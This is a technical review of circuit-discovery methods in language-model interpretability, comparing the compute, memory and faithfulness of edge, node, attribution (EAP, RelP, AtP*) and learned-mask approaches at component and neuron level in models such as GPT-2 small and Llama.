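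Edge methods score up to N(N − 1)/2 connections among N units, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of edges. The count depends on the rules for drawing the graph. Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, which removes some edges, but separate query, key and value inputs add others. Under these rules, the 12,090 pairs of components in GPT-2 small become 32,491 edges. The same rules give 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B if every head keeps its own key and value inputs.

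Learned masks need one trainable number per unit and a training run. Haider and colleagues trained 55,465 such numbers for GPT-2 small, which has 124.5 million weights. Even 1,179,648 masks would equal only about 0.1 per cent of the number of weights in Llama-3.2-1B. The main burden is the training run, whose length depends on how many steps the masks need to settle, and that number does not follow directly from N.

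| Method | What to count | 528 components | 1,179,648 neuron-level units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Forward passes per prompt pair | 528 | 1,179,648 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | Forward and backward passes per prompt pair | 3 | 3 |
| Edge methods | Possible pairs | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Learned node masks | Trainable numbers | 528 | 1,179,648 |

### Storage for nodes and for edges

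At four bytes per number, a finished list of neuron-level scores for Llama-3.2-1B takes 4.7 MB. Computing the scores needs more memory, because the program has to hold the activation differences for every token position until the backward pass supplies the gradients. These differences take another 4.7 MB per position, or about 24 GB for 256 prompts of 20 tokens if the program processes them all together.

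Component-level scoring needs almost as much memory as neuron-level scoring, because the main difference is that it adds the coordinates' scores together. Each component has 2,048 coordinates, so the program must hold 528 × 2,048 = 1,081,344 differences per position, about 8 per cent fewer than at neuron level.

Edge scores take much more memory. A list of 7 × 10¹¹ of them would take up 2.8 terabytes. A program could keep only the highest scores as it runs, but it would still have to compute them all.

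Learned edge masks also need far more memory during training. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) train a mask for every edge, so each later component reads its own mixture of clean and corrupt outputs instead of the shared residual stream. The program must therefore store all earlier outputs and compute a separate sum for each later component. A node mask avoids this because it changes a unit's output in the same way for every later component, so the model can add the result to the stream as usual.

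Learning a mask for every edge between hidden MLP neurons in different layers of Llama-3.2-1B, ignoring attention, would require about 8 billion masks, since there are 120 pairs of layers with 8,192 × 8,192 possible edges in each. Bhaskar and colleagues and Haider and colleagues both train with Adam, which keeps two running averages per mask in addition to the mask and its gradient. At four bytes per number, this comes to 129 GB. Storing a separate 2,048-number input for each neuron would take another 1.07 GB for every token position. Smarter programming could reduce these amounts, but the totals show why edge methods usually stop at heads and MLP sublayers.

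### Measured times at component and neuron level

Seth and colleagues timed the scoring of components and neuron-level units on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, using 256 prompt pairs. EAP took 82 seconds for components and 77 seconds for neuron-level units. EAP-IG took 140 seconds for components and 147 seconds for neuron-level units. These differences are probably noise, since they are small, go in opposite directions and come from one run per setting.

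These results seem inconsistent with another part of the same paper, where Seth and colleagues write that neuron-level scoring gives a finer circuit "at higher discovery cost". They also describe reading MLP sublayers after the nonlinear function, as they did in this experiment, as more resource-intensive. For attribution scores of nodes, the measurements are as expected, since the number of passes is the same and the intermediate results are nearly the same size. Finer scoring does take more resources with exact patching, where every additional unit needs its own pass, and with any method that works on edges. It also takes more memory when a program moves from the residual output of an MLP sublayer to its hidden neurons, although the increase is small compared with the rest of the computation.

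The timings are also too coarse to detect a small increase in computation. If EAP-IG used five points, as Hanna and colleagues recommended, it would need about four times as much computation as EAP, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. It took less than twice as long, so much of the measured time was probably fixed work, such as loading the model and preparing the prompts. Runs on other models also suggest this. Component-level EAP-IG took from 86 seconds for GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a span of years, to 366 seconds for Phi-2 on IOI. Phi-2 has about 23 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but the run took only about four times as long.

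In another test, a neuron-level method was even faster than a component-level one. Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Component-level EAP-IG took 4.5 minutes, while neuron-level IBCircuit, which trains masks, took 2.7 minutes for 43,008 units. But both times include evaluation, and the EAP-IG circuit went through more tests.

### The cost of testing edges one by one

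The biggest differences appear between methods, not between levels. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, all at component level:

| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 25 |
| IBCircuit | 63 |
| EAP | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 140 |
| ACDC | 3,322 |

Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through the model, so it needs no backward pass. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that computes its own path between the two prompts instead of using a straight line, which roughly doubles the computation for the same number of steps. IBCircuit is fast here, but it processes all its examples in a single batch, and its memory use grows with model size. Seth and colleagues limited the six-way comparison to GPT-2 small because of this memory use.

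ACDC took 24 to 133 times as long as the other methods. These times include two faithfulness tests per circuit, which add a similar amount to every method's time, so the ratios for discovery alone are probably larger. If ACDC ran a separate test for each of the 32,491 edges, each test took about 0.1 seconds. Testing the 7 × 10¹¹ neuron-level pairs of Llama-3.2-1B at that speed would take about 2,200 years, and that model is slower to run than GPT-2 small. CircuitKIT offers ACDC only at component level.

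Published times for ACDC on this task and model vary widely. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 18,783 seconds with 200 examples and 40,759 seconds with 400. Their 200-example time is almost six times the figure from Seth and colleagues, who used 256 examples. The threshold, the hardware and the code can all affect the time, so times from different papers are only a rough guide to which method is faster.

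### Time against memory

Haider and colleagues compare their node masks with three other methods on GPT-2 small. One of these methods, DiscoGP, jointly learns masks for edges and individual weights.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks (Haider and colleagues) | 350 | 6.3 |
| EAP | 21 | 72.8 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 | 33.4 |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 | 17.6 |

EAP appears to be very fast. It used more than ten times as much memory as the node masks, but Haider and colleagues explain that it loaded the complete dataset as one batch. The method doesn't require this, because an EAP score is an average over prompt pairs. A program can process a few pairs at a time, add their scores to a running total and discard the activations. If the 72.8 GB covered 200 examples and memory use grew in proportion to their number, a batch of 32 would need about 12 GB.

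Bhaskar and colleagues also ran EAP on 100,000 examples with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. At the rate in the table, processing them in one batch would need about 36 terabytes, so they must have split the data into smaller batches. The memory column therefore compares particular programs and batch sizes. Edge Pruning's memory use depends more on the method itself, which must keep the earlier outputs separate even when the batch is small.

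The time column also needs care, because its figures probably come from two different GPUs. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning match those in Bhaskar and colleagues' paper to the second, which suggests that Haider and colleagues copied them. Bhaskar and colleagues used an H100, while Haider and colleagues ran their own method on an A100, which is older and generally slower. If anything, this difference makes the advantage of node masks look smaller than it is.

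Node masks are faster because each training step takes less time. With 200 examples, batches of 32 and 500 passes through the data, Haider and colleagues' training takes about 3,500 steps at 0.1 seconds each. Edge Pruning takes 3,000 steps at about 0.9 seconds each. Node masks also cover more units in this comparison, since Haider and colleagues score individual neurons while Edge Pruning works with heads and MLP sublayers. The finer method was still about eight times faster because it scored nodes instead of edges.

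The fastest method also depends on the number of examples. EAP processes every example, so its running time grows from 21 seconds for 200 examples to 12,260 seconds for 100,000. Edge Pruning always uses the same number of training steps and takes 3,042 seconds on the larger dataset. By these figures, EAP is faster up to about 25,000 examples, far more than most circuit studies use.

The difference between scoring nodes and scoring edges matters more in larger models. Haider and colleagues fitted their method for Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU with 40 GB of memory. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, and each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or about 1,120 GPU-hours. The tasks and training settings also differed, so the number of edges cannot account for the whole gap.

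### Lower precision for everything except the head under test

Some researchers have recently tried to reduce the time or memory the slower methods need without replacing them with a gradient estimate. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up ACDC by storing most of the model's numbers with fewer bits.

Rounding all weights and activations from 32 bits to 8 doesn't work for ACDC, which has to detect the small change in output from replacing one edge. An 8-bit number may be too coarse to record that change. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the smallest step of their 8-bit format as 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016, while ACDC's thresholds can be as low as 0.001. Small values can also be lost in addition. The format has only three bits for the digits after the leading 1, so the numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are 2 apart. Adding 0.9 to 16 therefore gives 16, and the edge's effect is lost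 in the residual stream.

Per Attention Head Quantization (PAHQ) uses the fact that ACDC tests one edge at a time. It keeps the head at the start of that edge in 32 bits, the other heads in 8 bits, and everything outside attention in 16 bits. When ACDC moves on to another head, PAHQ fetches that head's full-precision weights from the computer's main memory.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, PAHQ cut ACDC's running time by 79 per cent, from 99 minutes 18 seconds to 20 minutes 36 seconds, and its memory use by 32 per cent, from 6.23 to 4.24 GB. Its ranking of edges recovered the hand-made circuit almost as well as ordinary ACDC's, scoring 0.96 against 0.98, where random guessing would score 0.5. Rounding everything to 8 bits gave a score of 0.53.

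Most of the time saving comes from how the program schedules its work. PAHQ loads the weights for the next test while the current one is still running, and it computes the low-precision and high-precision parts in parallel. With both features switched off, the run took 94 minutes, hardly less than ordinary ACDC. It took 49 minutes with only advance loading and 72 minutes with only parallel computation.

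PAHQ makes each test about five times faster but doesn't reduce the number of tests. Moving from components to neuron-level units multiplies the number of nodes by 2,200 and the number of possible edges by 5 million, so a fivefold speedup makes little difference there. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHQ does not solve the problem of scale. They also expect it to help EAP much less, because EAP scores many edges at once and would need high precision for all of them.

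### A cheap method first, an expensive one second

The alternative is to run the more compute-intensive method on a smaller graph. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running EAP before Edge Pruning, and Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They first score all edges with EAP and remove those with low scores. Edge Pruning then trains masks on the remaining graph, starting from values based on the EAP scores.

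On IOI in GPT-2 small, with one H100, EAP took 4 seconds and Edge Pruning took 2,921. Running EAP first and then Edge Pruning took 1,579 seconds, 46 per cent less than Edge Pruning alone. All three approaches produced circuits of about 94 per cent sparsity. Gu and colleagues set the EAP threshold very low because some heads matter only in combination with others and score low individually. A stricter threshold might save more time, but it would also remove more of these heads before Edge Pruning could find them. They did not optimise the threshold, and they tested the combined method only on this task and model.

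Haider and colleagues instead trained node masks first, then pruned the edges between the remaining nodes. On IOI, the second step needed 1.34 GB in addition to the 6.27 GB for the node masks, while Edge Pruning on the complete model needed 33.4 GB. On a gendered-pronoun task, so few edges were left that the second step used less memory than the first.

The same idea could make exact patching practical for neurons. A researcher could score all 1,179,648 units of Llama-3.2-1B by attribution, which takes a minute or two, and then patch only the top 1,000. Under the earlier assumptions of 10 milliseconds per pass and 256 prompt pairs, the patching would take about 43 minutes instead of 35 days. It would correct the scores of units that attribution had ranked too high, but it would never test a neuron that attribution had wrongly ranked below the top 1,000.

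## Experiments that score neurons with gradients

Researchers scored neurons with gradients before anyone searched for whole circuits of neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the hidden MLP neurons that BERT uses to recall a fact. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is …", and scored each neuron using integrated gradients, raising its activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and averaging the gradient of the right answer's probability over those steps. They kept only neurons that scored highly for several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent.

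The high-scoring neurons did matter, although a fall of 29 per cent suggests that other parts of BERT contribute to the same facts. The experiment could not detect important neurons that had received low scores.

### Important units that attribution misses

In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied these missed units by comparing the attribution scores of attention heads and MLP neurons with their real patching effects. They found two common causes of low scores for important units and proposed a correction for each. The corrected method is called AtP*, where AtP stands for attribution patching.

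One cause is saturation in the attention weights. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's raw score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax, which turns raw scores into attention weights, gives the first token a weight of 0.998. Patching the head's query lowers the difference by 8, to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient at the clean point predicts a fall of only 0.02, because the softmax is almost flat there. AtP* therefore recomputes the softmax exactly for the patched queries and keys, and uses the gradient only for the steps after the softmax.

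The other cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit difference directly, and a later layer subtracts 2.2 in response. The true effect is 0.8. If the gradient overestimates that subtraction as 3, the neuron's score is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. When it blocks the later layer, the neuron scores 3, so its average is above zero. This correction needs a backward pass for every layer. Taking absolute values also discards the signs, so the scores of a component's parts no longer add up to the component's score.

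In tests on EleutherAI's open Pythia models, plain attribution patching beat the other fast search methods, and AtP* missed fewer important units than plain attribution patching did. Kramár and colleagues also proposed patching random groups of low-scoring units together to estimate how large an effect the ranking could still have missed.

### Neuron-level circuits for IOI in CircuitKIT

Seth and colleagues compared component-level and neuron-level circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. They removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of units and measured normalised faithfulness twice, once with the removed units' activations replaced by values from the corrupt run and once with them set to zero.

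| Level | Method | Corrupt activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | EAP | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Component | EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Neuron | EAP | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Neuron | EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With EAP-IG, the finer circuit was just as good under patching and somewhat worse under zeroing. With EAP, it was worse in both tests, and its zeroing score was negative.

The negative value here means that the zeroed model prefers the wrong name, the repeated one, though negative values don't always mean this. The average logit difference was 1.69 in the full model and −0.57 in the zeroed one, and the formula for F implies a corrupt baseline of about 0.02. A difference of −0.57 corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the repeated name. Restricting scores to between 0 and 1 would have changed this result to 0.

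Seth and colleagues attribute the inversion to noisy single-point gradients, which they expect to be most harmful for small units. This may be part of the explanation, but averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, doesn't reliably prevent inversions. In another of their experiments, a component-level EAP-IG circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 0.85 under patching and −2.61 under zeroing. Zeroing also removes any constant output that later layers rely on, and can remove units that suppress the wrong answer.

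The comparison is a weak test of neuron-level scoring because the circuits are so large. The neuron-level circuit keeps 825,754 of 1,179,648 units, or 70 per cent. Any two circuits of that size share at least 40 per cent of all units, however different their rankings are. The paper also does not report how many of the 353,894 removed units are MLP neurons, which could be all 131,072 of them or none.

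The patching score is also close to its ceiling. In component-level runs on six models and two tasks, it was never below 0.91 and often exactly 1.00. The zeroing score in the same runs varied from 0.24 to 1.00, so a difference of 0.11 between two levels in one model is small. That difference also comes from a single random seed. At component level, the EAP-IG circuit for Llama-3.2-1B did 7.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size, but there is no neuron-level random circuit to compare with.

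A high score in both tests does not show that a method has found a particular mechanism. In GPT-2 small, again with 70 per cent of the components kept, contextual decomposition scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under zeroing, but none of the fifteen components it ranked highest was among the heads in the hand-made IOI circuit.

### Relevance patching, step by step

A more demanding experiment asks how small a circuit can become before it stops working. Much of the recent evidence on this question comes from relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2025. RelP keeps the form of the attribution score, activation difference times gradient, but changes how the gradient passes back through the model. For a Llama model, it works as follows:

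1. Run the model normally and store its activations.
2. In the backward pass, hold the three quantities described earlier constant at their stored values: the normalisation divisor, the attention weights and the SiLU factor.
3. Wherever the MLP multiplies two signals that both depend on the residual stream, divide the gradient by two.
4. Multiply each neuron's activation difference by the gradient that reaches it. Without a corrupt prompt, use the activation itself, which amounts to comparing it with zero.

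The SiLU function, x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1, illustrates step 2. At x = −3, its value is −0.14 and its slope is −0.09. Its value at x = 0 is 0, so its average slope between the two points is about +0.05. This average is exactly σ(−3), the factor that RelP holds constant. The ordinary gradient therefore has the wrong sign for a comparison with zero, while RelP gives the exact change across this one function without running the model at several points to average the slope.

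The division by two in step 3 prevents double counting. A hidden neuron in Llama's MLP computes h = s · g · u, where g and u are linear functions of the sublayer's input and s is the constant factor from SiLU. If x = 1, g = 2x, u = 3x and s = 0.5, then h = 3. The gradient of h with respect to x is 0.5 × (2 × 3 + 3 × 2) = 6, so input times gradient gives 6, twice the neuron's value. Dividing by two gives the correct score of 3. Without the division, every MLP sublayer on a path would double the score, making it 1,024 times too large after ten sublayers.

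In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues prove that this rule conserves the total score from layer to layer when scores are activations multiplied by gradients, as in the version that compares with zero. When the comparison is with a corrupt prompt, the constants come only from the clean run, and the total need not equal the actual difference between the two runs.

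RelP holds the attention weights constant, so no gradient passes through them. If a neuron influences the answer by changing where a later head attends, its RelP score leaves out that effect. Several heads in the IOI circuit influence the answer this way. RelP suits tasks in which heads mainly carry information from a token they already attend to, as appears to be the case for subject–verb agreement.

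### Neurons against sparse-autoencoder features

Many researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as units instead of neurons. An SAE is a small separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. These entries are the features, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single recognisable concept. They score features in the same way as neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits made of SAE features are smaller than circuits made of neurons.

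The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. In the simplest, "The parents" requires "are" and the corrupt prompt "The parent" requires "is". In the others, a phrase such as "near the cars" stands between subject and verb, or the sentence contains a relative clause. For each kind, they scored units on 300 prompt pairs, kept the k highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

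The researchers tested each circuit for faithfulness by mean-ablating all units of the same type outside it, and for completeness by mean-ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because none of the behaviour should survive once the circuit is ablated. Completeness can detect backup units outside the circuit that faithfulness misses.

The SAEs had dictionaries eight times as wide as the vectors they described. The part of a vector that an SAE failed to reconstruct could enter the circuit as an additional node if its score was high enough. This favors the SAEs in the node count, because one such node can contain everything the dictionary missed.

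With integrated gradients, using hidden neurons instead of MLP outputs removed most of the SAEs' advantage, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. RelP eliminated the remaining difference. About 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 hidden neurons at each token position, and a neuron is counted as a separate unit at each position, so the circuit contains less than 0.05 per cent of the candidates.

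Two choices therefore produced the result. Scoring hidden neurons instead of MLP outputs had the larger effect, the hundredfold reduction described earlier. Changing the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP had a smaller effect. RelP improved circuits made of MLP outputs and of residual-stream coordinates, helped SAEs on MLP outputs slightly, and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. It also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

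The distribution of scores suggests why hidden neurons work well. Their scores vary more than those of other units and include more extreme values, so a few top-ranked neurons account for a larger share of the total score. The highest-scoring neurons also come from many layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two.

Hidden neurons also kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers scored units without corrupt prompts, and in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In Gemma-2-2B, hidden-neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits and came close to SAE circuits, even when the SAE had 65,000 features. The Gemma comparisons used integrated gradients, so they support using hidden neurons more than they support using RelP.

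RelP's advantage disappears at the component level. Arora and colleagues ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. On five tasks in Llama 3.1, RelP tied with plain EAP with corrupt activations at an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.74 for random selection. Arora and colleagues nevertheless call RelP the best method on this benchmark. A better gradient may matter more for neurons, because their individual errors can't cancel out inside a larger unit.

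The tests average out only units of the type under study, so the attention heads keep working normally while the MLP neurons are under test. The 200 neurons are therefore only the MLP part of the mechanism. The held-out sentences follow the same templates as the sentences used for scoring, so the experiment does not show that these neurons suffice for agreement in ordinary text.

A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When the researchers scored connections among the top 1,000 neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 edges, or roughly 100 per neuron, to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. (The paper calls this 10 per cent of the candidates, but its stated maximum of 500,000 edges per example would make it 20 per cent.) The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

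### Can anyone read the neurons?

Arora and colleagues examined whether individual neurons have recognisable roles when the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. Using automatically written descriptions of the neurons, the researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital".

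They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked how the answer changed. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital. A single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These results are better evidence of a neuron's role than a high score, because the researchers predicted what kind of change to expect. But the 23 neurons tested are not a typical sample of the 257, because the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions.

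In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues argue for building circuits from SAE features instead of neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we may learn little about what it represents from knowing that it matters for one task. They used a feature circuit to repair a classifier that had learned to judge a person's profession partly by gender. People inspected the features in the circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender, which requires features that a person can recognise.

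Some of the neurons in the agreement circuit support this objection. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun is negative on plural English subjects, which fits the task, but positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of the verb "to be able to". The highest-scoring neuron just before the verb is positive on the English word "it" and negative on some Russian nouns and pronouns. Only one of a neuron's meanings may come up in English agreement sentences, so the circuit can be small and faithful even if all its neurons have several meanings. The other meanings become a problem when someone deletes or retrains the neuron, since the change affects every text in which it is active.

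SAEs take extra computation to train and load. Arora and colleagues point out that SAEs cannot reconstruct part of the activation, and that some SAE features split one concept into several or absorb part of another. Their experiment shows that researchers can find small circuits without SAEs, but it doesn't show which units are easier to understand.

A third option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to separate from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

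For a set of simple coding tasks, the circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used one MLP neuron to detect quotation marks, another to distinguish single from double, and an attention head to carry this information to the end of the string. The researchers found the circuits by training masks, not from gradient scores. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so this approach offers little help for analysing or compressing an existing large model.

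### Using attribution as a first filter

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP scores to form hypotheses, which they tested by intervention. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia models, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", where another noun separates the subject from the verb. In pythia-1b, they reduced the main mechanism to 18 MLP neurons and one attention head.

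Most of the candidate neurons came from RelP. The researchers found a few more by identifying a direction in the activations that carries grammatical number, then looking for neurons that write in that direction. They removed three of the 21 candidates that made almost no difference. They found the head separately, by intervening on whole heads.

They tested the circuit with two measures. Let G be the log-probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the other verb form. Necessity is the share of G that disappears when the circuit's activations change to their averages:

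necessity = (G_original − G_averaged) / G_original

For sufficiency, they run the original sentence but give the circuit its activations from the sentence with the other subject, "The keys to the cabinet". The result is compared with what happens when the model reads that other sentence in full:

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_other)

On new sentences, G was 3.48 for the original and −3.48 for the other sentence. Averaging the circuit reduced G to 0.76, so necessity was 2.72 / 3.48 = 78 per cent. Swapping reduced it to −2.29, so sufficiency was 5.77 / 6.96 = 83 per cent. Sufficiency here means the circuit can push the model to the other verb while the rest of the model keeps running. The zeroing test in CircuitKIT instead measures whether the circuit works alone.

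Most of the effect comes from the head, which alone had a necessity of 67 per cent and a sufficiency of 68 per cent. Ten of the neurons act before the head, at the subject, and eight act after the head, at the position just before the verb. The researchers compared the circuit with a set containing the same head plus all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions they studied, about 115,000. That set had a necessity of 83 per cent and a sufficiency of 88 per cent, only five points more than the circuit on each measure.

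That comparison partly solves the main problem with using attribution as a filter, which is that low-scoring units are never tested individually. If RelP had overlooked many important neurons, the full set should have done much better than the 18. Yao and colleagues also report that changing the neurons outside the circuit had little effect on agreement. But they cannot rule out important units in the places they excluded. They left out the first MLP sublayer because averaging it disrupted the whole model, and they acknowledge that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

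The circuit also worked on sentences not used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, necessity was 73 per cent and sufficiency 82 per cent. The circuit failed when an adverb such as "often" came directly before the verb, perhaps because the last eight neurons respond partly to the kind of word at that position.

The same study followed agreement through training. The models learned the task within the first 2 per cent of training, but the neurons and heads responsible for it continued to change. In pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer were mainly responsible at first, and the head in the final circuit took over later. A circuit found in one version of a model may therefore not fit a later version, even if the two behave alike. The filter is quick and automatic, but finding the final circuit took a lot of manual work and several judgement calls. The researchers do not claim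 that the circuit is the smallest or the best.

### Testing rankings by removing weights

Both agreement studies looked for units that matter, but compressing a model requires finding the units at the other end of the ranking, which can be removed. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested both ends of the ranking for seven selectors in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers work at the same company as the developers of CircuitKIT, and the two papers share some authors.

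Their "neuron" is one row of any weight matrix in an attention or MLP sublayer, so it can be a coordinate of a query, a hidden MLP unit or a coordinate that a sublayer writes to the residual stream. They ranked all rows of a model together and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, first with the lowest-ranked 30 per cent set to zero and then with the highest-ranked 30 per cent set to zero instead. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing among, so lower is better. A good selector should raise perplexity only a little in the first test and a lot in the second.

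Two of the selectors are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on which RelP builds, and integrated gradients. A third combines their rankings. Wanda, a pruning method, multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs, and another selector uses the average size of each row's output. The remaining two use weight size alone and random choice. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include a measure of stability, the correlation between rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples:

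| Selector | Stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Combined ranking | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

The two most stable selectors were by far the worst at finding rows that the model could do without. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so assigning every token equal probability would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Both selectors left the model with a higher perplexity than that. A ranking that hardly changes between samples can still be wrong, so repeating a discovery run cannot replace testing the ranking by intervening on the model.

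Better rankings reduce the damage from this kind of removal, but even the best result in the table, a perplexity of 66, is far above the 11 that Seth and colleagues measured for the smaller, unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same benchmark.

Eswar and colleagues summarise each selector by subtracting the perplexity in the first test from that in the second. This measure is questionable because the second perplexity is so large that the first hardly affects the difference. LRP has the largest difference, about 8.3 million, although removing its lowest-ranked rows did over eight times as much damage as removing those ranked lowest by integrated gradients. Average activation also has a large positive difference, 790,875, even though both of its tests destroyed the model.

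A more useful check separates the choice of layers from the choice of rows. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as a selector had, but picked the rows within each layer at random. For integrated gradients, this raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so the rows chosen by its scores were ones the model could more easily spare. For LRP, it lowered perplexity from 830 to 459. The rows LRP ranked safest to remove were therefore worse choices than random rows from the same layers, and its advantage over Wanda must have come from choosing better layers. Eswar and colleagues correctly use these figures to show that the combined ranking does more than choose layers, but the figures also undermine the broader claim that attribution picks out the right rows.

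The researchers then applied the same intervention to refusal. They scored each row by how differently it affected refusal on matched harmful and harmless requests, and set the highest-scoring rows to zero. This made four instruction-tuned models refuse requests involving hate or crime while still answering most harmless ones. Removing random rows from the same layers did not have this effect.

LRP and integrated gradients both produced refusal, but their sets of rows hardly overlapped. Which method worked better also differed between Llama and Qwen models. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce the same change, and they do not claim that any one set is necessary. One set that works may be enough for editing a model. To claim that the highest-scoring rows are the model's own refusal mechanism, a researcher would also have to show that refusal depends on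 them.

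## Experiments that learn masks at several levels at once

Trained masks can account for interactions between units, unlike separate gradient scores. Haider and colleagues (ICML 2026) train masks for whole sublayers, heads and single units in one run.

### How a gate opens and closes

A mask value m of 1 gives a unit its clean activation, and 0 gives it the corrupt one. Every mask has to be 0 or 1 by the end of training, but gradient descent can only change numbers gradually. A sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, would make m trainable, but it never reaches exactly 0, so every unit would keep passing on a little clean information.

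The Hard Concrete gate solves this with random draws. Each unit has one trainable number, log α. At every training step, the program draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / 0.66)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The second line stretches s slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range, so m is exactly 0 when s is below 0.083 and exactly 1 when s is above 0.917. With log α = 0, the gate is fully closed in 17 per cent of draws, fully open in another 17 per cent, and somewhere in between in the rest. With log α = 3, it is fully open in 80 per cent of draws and fully closed in 1 per cent. These chances change smoothly with log α, which makes the gate trainable.

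Haider and colleagues minimise a loss with three terms:

L = (1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ L_sparse

- L_faith is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token predictions and the circuit's.
- L_task = max(0, margin − (logit of the right answer − logit of the wrong answer)). It falls to zero once the right answer leads by the chosen margin.
- L_sparse adds up, over all gates, the probability that the gate is not fully closed. For one gate, this is σ(log α + 1.58).

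The setting λ controls how strongly training pushes towards a small circuit. The researchers chose values between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the task and the model. Performance collapsed when λ exceeded about 0.975 in GPT-2 small and about 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B. They also rescaled the penalty within each level, because GPT-2 small has 36,864 hidden MLP neurons but only 144 heads. After this rescaling, if every level has the same weight, closing one head reduces the penalty as much as closing 256 hidden neurons.

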